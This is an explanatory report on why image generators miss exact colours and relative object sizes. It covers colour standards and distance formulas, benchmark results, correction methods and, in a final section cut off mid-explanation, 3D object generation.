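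When a prompt has two objects, attention makes it possible for a colour to leak from one to the other, and training seems to have a large effect on how often this happens. It is still unclear whether the same is true of long prompts. Researchers could test this by training a single model design on many accurately described scenes with five or more coloured objects, then checking whether colours still leak in new combinations.

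## Why is an exact colour hard to get even on one object?

An image generator can give a suitcase the wrong shade even when the image has no other object to confuse its colour with. In the test by Chai and colleagues, FLUX.1 dev matched the requested shade on only 56% of single objects. That may be accurate enough for an illustration, but not for a company whose logo uses one particular blue.

### Ways to specify a colour

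Everyday colour names each cover a range of shades, so people who need precision use a standard. One standard, the ISCC-NBS system from the Inter-Society Color Council and the US National Bureau of Standards, names colours at three levels of detail. Web designers can use a list of 147 names, each with a fixed value.

The most precise way to specify a colour is with a number code. An RGB code gives the amounts of red, green and blue light, each from 0 to 255. A hex code writes the same three numbers in base 16, with two digits for each, so #008080 means no red, 128 green and 128 blue.

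| System | Number of colours | What it calls teal |
|---|---|---|
| ISCC-NBS level 1 | 13 | Green |
| ISCC-NBS level 2 | 29 | Bluish green |
| ISCC-NBS level 3 | 267 | Moderate bluish green |
| Web colour names | 147 | Teal |
| RGB and hex codes | About 16.8 million | rgb(0, 128, 128) or #008080 |

### Measuring how far off a colour is

Differences between RGB values are a poor guide to how different two colours look. CIELAB gives each colour three other coordinates: $L$ for lightness, $a$ for green to red, and $b$ for blue to yellow. The distance between two colours is

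$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L)^2 + (\Delta a)^2 + (\Delta b)^2}$$

where each $\Delta$ inside the root is the difference in one coordinate.

To get from a hex code to CIELAB, software first converts each value $C$ into an amount of light between 0 and 1:

$$c = \left(\frac{C/255 + 0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4}$$

A value of 128 becomes 0.216, so it stands for only about a fifth of the maximum light. With $r$, $g$ and $b'$ as the resulting amounts of red, green and blue, the software computes three weighted sums that describe how the eye responds to the light:

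$$\begin{aligned} x &= 0.434r + 0.376g + 0.190b' \\ y &= 0.213r + 0.715g + 0.072b' \\ z &= 0.018r + 0.109g + 0.873b' \end{aligned}$$

The coordinates are then

$$L = 116\sqrt[3]{y} - 16, \qquad a = 500\left(\sqrt[3]{x} - \sqrt[3]{y}\right), \qquad b = 200\left(\sqrt[3]{y} - \sqrt[3]{z}\right)$$

Very dark colours need slightly different formulas. For teal, $x$, $y$ and $z$ are 0.122, 0.170 and 0.212, which give the first row of the table.

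| Colour | Hex code | $L$ | $a$ | $b$ | Distance from teal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teal | #008080 | 48.3 | −28.8 | −8.5 | 0 |
| Dark cyan | #008B8B | 52.2 | −30.6 | −9.0 | 4.4 |
| Teal in half the light | #005C5C | 34.9 | −22.8 | −6.7 | 14.8 |
| Turquoise | #40E0D0 | 81.3 | −44.1 | −4.0 | 36.6 |

For turquoise, the differences are 33.0, 15.2 and 4.4, so the distance is $\sqrt{33.0^2 + 15.2^2 + 4.4^2} = 36.6$. Chai and colleagues accepted any colour at a distance below 10, so dark cyan would pass as teal and turquoise would fail. Many researchers now use CIEDE2000, a corrected version of this distance that matches human vision better.

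The result also depends on which standard defines the target colour. The web colour orange is #FFA500, while the ISCC-NBS sample for orange is a darker, duller rgb(220, 125, 52). The two are about 30 units apart, so a hat that matches one exactly would fail a test against the other.

### GenColorBench

*GenColorBench* (Butt, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, October 2025) is the largest test of exact colours. Its 44,464 prompts combine 108 everyday objects with more than 400 colours, and each of nine models generated four pictures per prompt. The prompts cover five tasks: a named colour on one object, one coloured object in a scene, several coloured objects, an object that should match another object's colour, and a colour given as a number code.

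To score an image, a small vision-language model first checks that the object is there. Other software then outlines the object and removes parts that normally have a different colour, such as a car's tyres and windows. It reduces the remaining pixels to one representative colour, using a method meant to imitate how people see past shading. That colour has to be close enough to the target on three measures, including CIEDE2000, usually within 5 units. The target's closest neighbours in the same naming system also count as correct, so dark cyan would probably pass as teal.

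The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ISCC-NBS levels 2 and 3 and the web colours.

| Model | Named colour, one object | One coloured object in a scene | Several coloured objects | Colour matching another object | Number code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 50 | 21 | 11 | 18 | 9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 46 | 22 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| FLUX.1 | 34 | 19 | 10 | 22 | 9 |
| Sana | 50 | 18 | 7 | 15 | 16 |
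| PixArt-α | 50 | 13 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| PixArt-Σ | 47 | 17 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| OmniGen2 | 42 | 24 | 10 | 19 | 17 |
| BLIP3o | 41 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 28 |
| Janus Pro | 30 | 16 | 8 | 18 | 4 |

No model got more than half the named colours right, even with one object. Accuracy was much lower still for scenes, although only one object in each had a requested colour. Part of that drop may come from the task itself, which is also meant to catch colours that spread to the surroundings. Objects in a scene also tend to be smaller and less evenly lit.

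FLUX.1's overall score of 34% for named colours looks too low, because its scores for the same paper's seven object categories average about 41%. For Sana and both PixArt models, the category average is within about a point of the overall score. FLUX.1's place in the ranking is therefore uncertain.

Finer naming systems gave lower scores. On clothing, for example, FLUX.1 got 60% of the 29 level 2 colours right, 52% of the level 3 colours and 40% of the web colours. However, the level 2 test is more forgiving, because the scoring counts neighbouring colours as correct, and neighbours are further apart when there are only 29 colours.

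Models were 8% to 20% less accurate on intermediate colours than on basic ones such as blue. They did best with "light" colours and worse with "dark" ones, and their accuracy on "-ish" names, such as "greenish blue", was often below 35%. "Greenish blue" may be difficult because both words name colours, and a model that gives "greenish" too little weight will draw blue. Such names may also be rare in captions.

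### Objects that have a usual colour

It is harder for models to recolour an object that nearly always has the same colour. The table shows GenColorBench accuracy in percent for named colours on three kinds of object.

| Model | Clothing and accessories | Animals | Fruit and vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sana | 56 | 52 | 29 |
| PixArt-α | 53 | 47 | 31 |
| PixArt-Σ | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| FLUX.1 | 51 | 37 | 29 |

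All four models did much worse on fruit and vegetables than on clothing. Butt and colleagues attribute this to training data, in which shirts come in every colour but bananas are nearly always yellow, so a model tends to make a banana yellow even when the prompt asks for blue. They make the same argument about animals, but the evidence there is weaker, because Sana coloured animals slightly more accurately than vehicles, which it got right 49% of the time.

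These averages combine usual and unusual colours, so they can't show how much better a model does with a yellow banana than with a blue one. A direct comparison of the two would give stronger evidence.

Models also produce some colours more often than others. In a sample of 10,000 pictures per model, black, grey and brown dominated in every category except fruit and vegetables. Butt and colleagues link this to the colours that captions mention most.

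### Light, shadow and material

An object's pixels can be the wrong colour even when its surface colour is correct. A teal suitcase that receives half as much light has pixels near #005C5C, which is 14.8 units from teal, so it would fail the 10-unit test. Glossy leather adds white highlights, and a red wall nearby can give the whole suitcase a red tint.

If every pixel of a suitcase were exactly #008080, it would look like a flat paper cut-out. In a realistic picture, a colour code can therefore only describe how the surface would look under neutral light. Many tests try to allow for this by measuring an object's main or average colour, but shadows still affect the result. Some of the failures in GenColorBench are probably objects of the right colour shown in dim or tinted light.

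Lighting also makes exact colours harder to learn. If one training photograph shows a teal suitcase in sunlight and another shows it in shade, the word "teal" is paired with very different pixel colours. A model can still learn roughly what teal looks like, but it has little chance to learn an exact value.

People's preferences may also affect colour accuracy. *Too Vivid to Be Real?*, by Fang, Jia and colleagues, reports that human raters often favour exaggerated saturation and contrast, and that automatic scores trained on their preferences are often higher for such images too. As a result, pictures often look too vivid even when the prompt asks for realism. If developers train a model to get high ratings, it may learn to make a muted teal brighter than the user wanted.

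### Why number codes are hard

Most models in GenColorBench got less than 10% of colour codes right, even though a code should be the clearest way to ask for a colour. *NumColor* (Butt, Hernández and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, examines why. It shows that text encoders such as CLIP and T5 split a code into pieces. For example, #FF5733 becomes "#", "FF", "57" and "33", none of which means a colour. In the paper's examples, each piece drew attention to unrelated parts of the picture.

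The team also tested whether five text encoders give similar lists of numbers to colours that look alike. The encoders did this fairly well for colour names, but about 60% worse for hex and RGB codes. Captions do little to help models learn these codes, because they rarely contain them.

Encoders built from language models may do better. In GenColorBench, the three best models on number codes (BLIP3o, OmniGen2 and Sana) all use a language model or vision-language model to read the prompt. The models that rely on T5, with or without CLIP, scored between 6% and 9%. But Janus Pro also builds on a language model and scored only 4%, so using one isn't enough by itself.

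Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case in *Paint-Anything* that splitting isn't the whole problem. They found that Qwen3-4B, a small language model, can give plausible descriptions of the colours that raw hex codes represent. The image generator FLUX.2 klein 4B uses a Qwen3 model as its text encoder, so useful information about the code may well reach the generator.

This generator still doesn't reproduce colours well from hex codes. Xie and colleagues ran the test by Chai and colleagues on it twice, once with colour names and once with the matching hex codes. For single objects, it scored 74% with names and 34% with codes. The objects and target colours were the same, so the 40-point drop comes from how the prompt expressed the colour. FLUX.1 dev scored only 56% with names, which suggests that newer models have become better at named shades.

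### Teaching models to use a colour value

*NumColor* replaces the pieces of a code with a single new input. A small program finds the code in the prompt and converts it to CIELAB. The system then looks the colour up in a table of 6,707 reference colours, spaced 5 units apart, each with a learned list of numbers. For a colour between the reference points, it averages the lists of the eight nearest ones, with weights

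$$w_j = \frac{e^{-d_j/2}}{\sum_i e^{-d_i/2}}$$

where $d_j$ is the distance to reference colour $j$. If only two reference colours counted, at distances of 1 and 3, they would get 73% and 27% of the weight. The result goes into T5 before it processes the sentence, so T5 can still connect the colour with "suitcase".

To avoid the lighting problem, the team trained this table on 500,000 computer-made pictures in which they set each object's surface colour exactly. The team used FLUX for training, but the table also worked with Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the two PixArt models without further training. They report 4 to 9 times as many correct number codes across the five models.

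*Paint-Anything* keeps the hex code in the prompt and trains the image network to interpret it. The training data has 500,000 examples built from real photographs, with a hex code for each object's main colour. When the team checked 100 of these labels by eye, 96 matched the colour they saw. They also added single-colour squares, each paired with its code, to give the model examples without shadows.

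For evaluation, Xie and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts with random hex codes. They measured the average error $m$ across the red, green and blue values of each object's average colour, and turned it into a score:

$$s = 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\max(0,\, m - 16)}{48}\right)$$

An error of up to 16 gets full marks and an error of 64 or more gets none. If the request is for teal, dark cyan scores 100, teal in half the light scores 83 and turquoise scores 0. The score is therefore more tolerant of shadows than a strict 10-unit limit. It is not a percentage of correct pictures.

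| Model | One object | Two objects |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 25 | 21 |
| Qwen-Image | 26 | 24 |
| Z-Image Base | 32 | 35 |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | 37 | 37 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 51 | 52 |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B with *Paint-Anything* training | 73 | 64 |

The untrained FLUX.2 models scored about the same with one object as with two, so they seem to struggle more with producing the colour that the code stands for than with putting it on the right object.

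The training took only 4,000 steps on four graphics processors. It nearly doubled the smaller model's score, putting it well ahead of FLUX.2 dev, a model about seven times its size. In the single-object test by Chai and colleagues, the smaller model's score with colour codes rose from 34% to 78%, close to its new score of 81% with colour names. The text encoder stayed unchanged, so the image network could learn to use information the encoder already provided.

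Training on the labelled photographs alone raised the average score for one and two objects from 37 to 44. Putting a tag around each code to mark it as a colour then raised it to 57. Adding the plain squares raised it to 64, and using them only for the noisiest steps raised it to 69. In two examples that Xie and colleagues examined, a plain square's colour had already settled by the end of those steps, so the model had little left to learn from it in later ones.

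The gains also appear on GenColorBench, a test that Xie and colleagues didn't design. When colours were given as number codes, the training raised FLUX.2 klein 4B's score from 34% to 58%, so about four in ten colours still missed the target. FLUX with *NumColor* scored 52%, but this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods because the base models differ.

Older methods are less flexible. ColorPeel learns new words for specific colours from examples, which works for a few brand colours but requires more training for each new one. ColorWave needs no training and adjusts the model's internal signals as it generates the image. On the 1,000 prompts with random codes, ColorPeel averaged 40 and ColorWave 47, compared with 69 for *Paint-Anything*. BBQ-to-Image uses a structured prompt that gives each object a position and an RGB value.

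### Why small AI judges can't check shades

A company might want a vision-language model to check whether a picture uses its brand colour. Butt and colleagues tested seven such models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,464 computer-generated pictures of single objects in known colours. No model was right more than about 12% of the time when asked for the name or hex code of a web colour. The best model was right 25% of the time when given the full list of names to choose from.

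Yes/no questions, such as whether a car is bluish green, should be much easier. On the level 2 colours, the best model scored 49% in the paper's main results but 64% in a more detailed table. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but even 64% is poor, since random guessing would get about half right. GenColorBench's software identified 96% of the level 2 colours and 92% of the web colours.

The software's advantage makes sense because it calculates the colour from the pixels, while a vision-language model has mostly learned to describe pictures in words. But the software probably did better on these clean, simple pictures than it would on more complex ones, and much larger models may judge colour better than the small ones in this test. Small models can still be useful for spotting broad differences, such as a red suitcase where the prompt asked for teal.

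### Brand colours in the newest products

There is much less evidence about the leading commercial models. One small comparison comes from IMG.LY, which makes design software. Its *Benchmark prompts* includes a scene with a coat in #F4C430 that should fill 15% of the picture and a sky in #F6A15C that should fill 40%. The company uses CIEDE2000 to measure the difference between each requested colour and the result. The table shows some of the colour scores, out of 5, from its *GenAI Benchmarks*.

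| Model | Colour score |
|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 4.11 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 4.00 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 3.78 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 3.67 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.22 |
| FLUX 3 Image | 3.00 |
| FLUX.2 | 2.78 |
| Qwen Image 3.0 | 2.56 |

Each score is an average of nine pictures, so one extra point on one picture raises it by 0.11, which is the whole difference between the first two models. The gap between GPT Image 2 and FLUX.2 is 12 times as large and probably reflects a real difference. The scores suggest that the best products get fairly close to a requested colour code but don't reproduce it reliably.

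Users can avoid the problem for flat artwork, such as a logo, by setting the colour afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* describes an option to produce a logo as an SVG file, which stores shapes and colours as text instead of pixels. A designer can then replace the colour in the file with the exact brand code. This is harder with a realistic picture of a suitcase, because the highlights and shadows have to change along with the surface colour.

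## Why do objects come out at the wrong size?

A generator can draw a hat that is too large for the suitcase beside it, or ignore a size that the user stated. Both errors are harder to detect than a wrong colour, because an object's size in a picture also depends on its distance from the camera.

### Size and distance

In *PhyScale*, Li and colleagues approximate an object's length in the picture, in pixels, as

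$$\ell \approx \kappa\,\frac{fS}{d}$$

Here $S$ is the object's real length, $d$ is its distance from the camera, and $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. The factor $\kappa$ allows for the object's shape and angle. A pencil pointing at the camera looks short, so its $\kappa$ is small. Doubling both $S$ and $d$ leaves $\ell$ unchanged, so you can't tell from the number of pixels whether an object is small and close or large and far away.

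The focal length cancels out when we compare two objects in the same picture:

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{hat}}}{\ell_{\text{case}}} \approx \frac{S_{\text{hat}}}{S_{\text{case}}}\times\frac{d_{\text{case}}}{d_{\text{hat}}}\times\frac{\kappa_{\text{hat}}}{\kappa_{\text{case}}}$$

Suppose a hat and a suitcase look equally wide and have the same $\kappa$. If they are equally far away, they are equally wide. If the suitcase is twice as far away, it is twice as wide as the hat.

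The same reasoning applies to edits. Making an object $s$ times larger and moving it $m$ times farther away multiplies its length in the picture by $s/m$. PhyScale made the cone 2.13 times larger and moved it 1.91 times farther away, so its length in the picture should change by a factor of $2.13/1.91 \approx 1.12$.

Li and colleagues also tested 57 cases in which an object had the correct size and only its distance changed. A test based on the object's size in the picture reported an error in all 57, while PhyScale's method did so in 7.

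### How often sizes look wrong

GenScale, which Li and colleagues released in September 2026, tests relative scale with 900 entries and 1,643 pairs of objects.

| Task | Entries | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Draw familiar objects at natural depths | 200 | 570 |
| Draw familiar objects at about the same distance from the camera | 200 | 573 |
| Draw a product with a person, given its dimensions | 300 | 300 |
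| Find and correct a size error in a picture | 100 | 100 |
| Correct a size error, given exact instructions | 100 | 100 |

The prompts for the first two tasks name two to four objects from a list of 97 but give no sizes. The list leaves out people, dogs, bags and chairs because their sizes vary too much. In each prompt, the largest object is between 4 and 20 times as long as the smallest.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rates each pair on a five-point scale, using the picture and the objects' real lengths. A score of 3 means the relative size is within about 20% of the correct value. Scores of 2 and 4 mean an object is 20% to 60% too small or too large, and scores of 1 and 5 mean a bigger error. If an object is missing or unrecognisable, the pair doesn't count, so omissions don't lower the results.

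Nine people rated 527 pairs on the same scale to calibrate the judge, Gemini. Gemini matched their most common answer on 63% of pairs and was within one point of it on 97%. A typical person matched the consensus of the other eight on 58% and was within one point of it on 93%. Gemini is therefore about as reliable as one person, though people also often disagree about borderline sizes.

The next table gives the percentage of pairs with a plausible relative size. The last two columns give the percentage with mean regression, in which the smaller object is too large or the larger one too small.

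| Model | Plausible, both layouts | Plausible, natural depths | Plausible, same distance | Mean regression, natural depths | Mean regression, same distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 56.5 | 65.1 | 47.8 | 15.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 51.9 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 12.1 | 35.8 |
| Grok Imagine | 46.6 | 58.7 | 34.7 | 26.9 | 61.1 |
| Z-Image Turbo | 46.2 | 53.4 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 39.8 | 53.1 | 27.0 | 37.5 | 67.6 |
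| FLUX.2 | 33.9 | 45.5 | 23.3 | 40.4 | 69.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 31.0 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 46.7 | 70.0 |

Even the best model gets the relative size wrong in more than four pairs out of ten. In *Imag-Eval*, the two best models got relative size right about 85% of the time, but that test checked only which object was larger. A model could pass it by drawing a toaster smaller than a fridge, even if the toaster was three times too big.

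### Why small things grow and large things shrink

Mean regression accounts for most of the weaker models' errors, including about five in six of those made by FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The two best models behave differently when objects are at natural depths. GPT-Image-2 got 49% of those pairs wrong, but only 12% of them showed mean regression. If both figures cover the same pairs, the other 37% had errors in the opposite direction, such as small objects that were too small.

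Mean regression was more common in all seven models when the objects had to be at about the same distance from the camera. Perspective explains much of this. Suppose a fridge is six times as tall as a toaster, but a model tends to draw it only twice as tall. If the toaster is a third as far from the camera as the fridge, the fridge should look $6/3 = 2$ times as tall, so the picture is correct. If they are side by side, the same proportions make the toaster three times too large relative to the fridge.

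With natural depths, Li and colleagues found that generators placed the smaller object closer to the camera in 79% of comparisons. Photographers do the same, so this isn't an error in itself, but it can hide a model's tendency to make sizes too similar. Distances are also harder to estimate in these pictures, so the judge may miss some errors. The same-distance results are probably a better guide to whether a model can keep real proportions.

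The way people take photographs may cause some of the mean regression. We usually get close to a spoon and stand back from a truck, so each fills much of its photograph. A model that learns how much of the picture each object usually fills will make the spoon too large when it draws both in one picture.

Limited space may add to the problem. If a truck fills a picture 1,024 pixels wide, an object one-twentieth as long gets only 51 pixels. A model that compresses each side 16-fold represents that length with about three grid cells, which leaves little room for recognisable detail. Making the object bigger avoids this. Both explanations fit the results, but testing them would require training the same model on photographs with different framing.

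### Products beside people

GenScale's product task is closer to advertising. The model receives a photograph of a product, its dimensions, and a request to show the product with a suitable part of the body. The task pairs products under 30 cm with a hand, for instance, and products over a metre with a whole person.

Sizes were plausible in 79% of GPT-Image-2's pictures, 76% of Nano Banana 2's and 63% of FLUX.1 Kontext's. The figure was 53% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an add-on that lets it use the product photograph. The best models made size errors of more than 60% about 2% of the time.

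These scores are higher than those for familiar objects, but they don't show how much the stated dimensions helped. A model may make a lamp or a mug roughly the right size without them, and the test has no version that leaves them out. The judge's scores also matched people's less closely here, with a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.85 for familiar objects. This may be partly because most products were close to the right size, which left little variation to measure. The three-point gap between the top two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better at getting sizes right.

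When models get a product's size wrong, they usually make it too large. This may come from advertising photographs, which often show the product close to the camera. The task also encourages this by requiring the product to be as visible as in a catalogue. The reference photograph may contribute too, because a product that fills the frame gives no clue to its real size. These errors could easily mislead shoppers, since a small lamp beside a person would look like a big one.

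### When the user asks for a particular size

Knowing typical sizes isn't enough when the user asks for an unusual one, such as a hat as wide as a car.

GenScale tests whether models can follow exact resizing instructions. Li and colleagues took 100 pictures with a size error and edited each one in two ways. In the first, the model had to find the error and decide how to correct it. In the second, the instructions named the object to change, the object to compare it with, the direction of the change and the exact factor. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the object's size was plausible after each edit.

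| Editor | Finds the error itself | Exact instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 40.2 | 66.3 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 32.0 | 33.7 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 28.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 21.2 | 36.2 |

GPT-Image-2 did much better with exact instructions, which means that much of its difficulty was working out what to change. Nano Banana 2 barely improved, which suggests that it had trouble making the change even when told exactly what to do. About a fifth of the unedited pictures passed, although Li and colleagues had chosen them for their errors. The judge's verdicts probably vary between runs, so differences of a few points aren't informative.

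In *GenSpace*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked nine models for pictures of two objects of the same kind, with one a given number of metres bigger, taller, longer or wider than the other. A picture got full marks if the error was at most 33%, and the score fell to zero at 44%. The models scored between 24 and 31 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 30, only a little above the 25 of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older model. When the requests were about where objects should be as seen from the camera, GPT-4o scored 95 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 52.

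Changing the number of metres had little effect on GPT-4o's pictures, which suggests that the model wasn't using the numbers as measurements. Models did even worse at resizing an object in an existing picture by a given number of metres, scoring from 7 to 18. The exact scores are uncertain because the automatic scorer agreed with people on only 65% of the size pictures. These results date from May 2025, so current models may do better.

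In *Everything in Its Place*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on a newer benchmark that includes requests such as "three times taller than". The 1,230 prompts were about 60 words long, and each had ten spatial requirements. The researchers conclude that models are good at drawing the right objects but still struggle with spatial reasoning, which includes comparative size, how close objects are and which one hides another.

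Users can also specify a size as a share of the picture, which avoids the problem of distance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4*, gave models prompts that stated each object's position and size on a numbered canvas. Stable Diffusion 1.5 got the size right, to within 3.9% of the picture's width, for only about 2% of objects. Their system, Control-GPT, had GPT-4 write code for a simple sketch, then used the sketch to guide the image model, and got about 22% right. ControlNet, an existing system for drawing from sketches, got about 15% right with the same GPT-4 sketches, so most of the improvement came from adding a sketch. Control-GPT got both objects' sizes and positions right in only 14% of cases.

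It is less clear how well current models handle deliberately unrealistic sizes, because *FineGRAIN*'s results on scale are for older models. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tests prompts that contradict how the world normally works, but it covers scientific cause and effect, not size. Models did worse when the prompt didn't state what the picture should show, and stronger models, such as Qwen-Image, didn't always do correspondingly better on these prompts. If size works the same way, "a hat as wide as the car beside it" should work better than a story that only implies a giant hat.

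### More objects, smaller objects

The number of objects a prompt asks for also affects their size. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) gave models prompts such as "a photo of four cribs" and changed only the number, keeping the starting noise the same. The table gives the typical area of one object's bounding box as a percentage of the picture.

| Model | Two requested | Four | Eight | Twelve | Twenty | Thirty |
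|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 27.2 | 16.2 | 10.7 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | 26.5 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15.9 | 10.7 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 29.4 | 15.3 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

If the objects together always filled the same share of the picture, the area $A$ of each one would be proportional to $1/n$ for $n$ objects. Yue and Vance measured the exponent $b$ in

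$$A \propto n^{b}$$

For requests of two to eight objects, the exponent $b$ was about −1.0 for Qwen-Image and between −0.70 and −0.75 for the other three models. With an exponent of −0.7, requesting four times as many objects reduces the area of each to $4^{-0.7} \approx 38\%$ and its length to about 62%.

As the requested number of objects rises, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium makes each object smaller until the number reaches around ten, which is also where it stops following the requested number. FLUX.2 klein continues to shrink them up to about 25. In that model, changing "twelve" to "twenty-five" in the prompt for only the first 12 of 50 steps affected size as much as changing it for all 50. The number therefore affects size early, while the model is setting the layout. The automatic detector misses some small objects in crowded pictures, so the figures for the highest requested numbers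 are less reliable.

A photographer would also step back to fit more cribs into the frame, so this shrinkage isn't necessarily a mistake. But it can conflict with the rest of the prompt. In "six large hats", the number makes each hat smaller in the picture, while "large" may mean that each hat should be bigger. There is no conflict if "large" means larger than the suitcase and the suitcase shrinks too.

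Yue and Vance also added size and distance words to requests for 12 to 30 objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Calling the objects "tiny" reduced their typical area to 72% of what it was without the word, while adding "seen from far away" reduced it to 47%. A user who wants objects to take up less of the picture may therefore do better to ask for a more distant view. These measurements don't show whether the "tiny" cribs looked like miniature cribs or ordinary ones farther away.

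### Correcting a finished picture

ReScale, the correction system that Li and colleagues built alongside GenScale, repeatedly edits a picture until the sizes look plausible:

1. A vision-language model receives the picture and the objects' real sizes. In the main tests, it also receives the judge's scores and explanations.
2. It picks an object to change and another to compare it with. It then estimates how much to resize the object, allowing for distance, and where it should touch the surface below.
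3. Other software cuts out the object, fills in the background and inserts the object at its new size.
4. The vision-language model checks the result and starts another round if it sees an obvious error.

It leaves the picture alone if it finds no clear error or if an edit seems too risky.

Li and colleagues measure error as the average distance from the ideal score of 3. ReScale reduced this error for all seven generators, including from 1.02 to 0.52 for FLUX.2 and from 0.59 to 0.38 for Nano Banana 2. Four people also rated pictures before and after correction. The share with plausible sizes rose from 12% to 88% for 77 representative pictures and from 37% to 66% for 35 harder ones.

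ReScale also reduced the error from 1.26 to 0.55 on the flawed pictures from the resizing task. But GPT-Image-2 had an error of 0.41 on nearly the same pictures when it was given exact instructions. A strong image editor may therefore need little more than the right resize factor, which ordinary users would find hard to supply.

*PhyScale*, a later system by three of the four GenScale researchers, calculates the factor from geometry. It uses the horizon and the point where an object touches the ground to estimate how far away the object is. It then places an imaginary box with the object's typical dimensions at that point and scales the box by a factor $\alpha$ until it looks as long as the object in the picture. An $\alpha$ of 1.6 means that the object is 60% larger than usual.

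Relative sizes are right when every object has the same $\alpha$. To achieve this, PhyScale chooses a common value $m$ and multiplies the size of each object $i$ by

$$\frac{m}{\alpha_i}$$

Suppose the hat has an $\alpha$ of 1.6 and the suitcase 0.8, so the hat is twice as large as it should be compared with the suitcase. The system can fix this in several ways:

| Common value $m$ | Hat | Suitcase |
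|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Half as large | Unchanged |
| 1.13 | 0.71 times as large | 1.41 times as large |
| 1.6 | Unchanged | Twice as large |

The system then searches for a position for each resized object. A suitcase twice as large might bump into the hat or extend beyond the frame, so the system may move it back. It first tries to avoid collisions and unsupported objects, then to keep objects in the frame and avoid unwanted overlaps. Among equally good plans, it chooses the one that changes the picture least.

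PhyScale carries out the plan with an adapted version of the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit. It gives the editor new coordinates that set the place and size of each piece of the object in the picture. Li and colleagues trained the editor on 2,468 pairs of computer-made 3D scenes, before and after a change, so it could learn how shadows, points of contact and hidden parts should change with the object.

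The comparison of PhyScale with ReScale used pictures of familiar objects from all seven generators. For the last two rows, five people each compared 105 pairs of corrected pictures, giving 525 judgements for each question. Judgements not counted in those rows were ties.

| | ReScale | PhyScale |
|---|---|---|
| Average size error, judged by Gemini (0.91 before correction) | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Average size error, judged by GPT | 0.73 | 0.68 |
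| Average size error, judged by Claude | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Time per picture | 98 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Cost per picture | $0.70 | $0.04 |
| Judgements preferring its relative sizes | 78 | 195 |
| Judgements preferring it as more natural | 44 | 323 |

Gemini's scores probably favour ReScale, because ReScale uses those scores to decide what to correct. The other two judges don't have this problem, and both rate PhyScale slightly higher. People preferred PhyScale's pictures by a clearer margin, especially for naturalness, but the 105 pairs they compared came only from cases where the two systems produced different results.

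PhyScale's measurements are still often wrong. In tests with three objects and known dimensions, it found the object with the wrong size and estimated the correction to within 20% in 57% of computer-made scenes and 44% of realistic ones. Gemini's rates were 45% and 39%. Much of PhyScale's advantage seems to come from its editor. Li and colleagues combined this editor with ReScale's Gemini-based diagnosis and tested the combination on 196 pictures. Its error was lower than the full PhyScale system's when Gemini or Claude was the judge, and about the same when GPT was. But it cost $0.50 per picture, versus $0.06 for PhyScale, so the main benefit of the geometric measurements is their low cost.

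Both systems need an expected size for each object. Typical dimensions work well for a toaster but less well for a suitcase, which might be a cabin bag or a trunk. Small errors in these dimensions may not matter much. When Li and colleagues replaced PhyScale's default sizes with a language model's estimates, fewer than 1% of corrections changed direction. PhyScale also assumes that objects rest on the ground or another surface, so it isn't designed for a hanging lamp or a balloon.

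A system that corrects hats to their typical size will also shrink a giant hat that the user asked for, unless someone replaces the default size with the one requested in the prompt.

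## What changes when the output is a 3D object?

A user who asks for a teal suitcase in 3D gets an object they can turn around, light differently and put in a room. Most systems deliver it as a mesh, a surface made of small connected triangles with colours on them. The three main methods for generating such an object from a text prompt each keep some of the errors of image models and add others.

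| Route | Errors shared with image models | Errors it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust a 3D shape until its views satisfy an image model | Whatever the image model gets wrong | Repeated faces, pictures painted on flat shapes, colours that are too strong |
| Generate the object directly from the text | Properties on the wrong object, wrong numbers | Often more of the same, because captioned 3D objects are scarce |
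| Generate a picture, then turn it into an object | Everything that is wrong in the picture | Invented backs and sides, light and shadow in the surface colour |

### Adjusting a shape until its views look right

Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022) introduced the first route in *DreamFusion*, which needs no 3D training data. It starts from a random neural radiance field, a small network that gives the colour and density of every point in a space. It then repeats four steps 15,000 times:

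1. Choose a random camera position and a random light.
2. Render a picture of the object, 64 pixels wide.
3. Add noise to the picture and have an image model, Imagen, predict that noise from the noisy picture and the prompt.
4. Adjust the object so that its picture fits the prompt slightly better.

The method, called score distillation, computes the adjustment from

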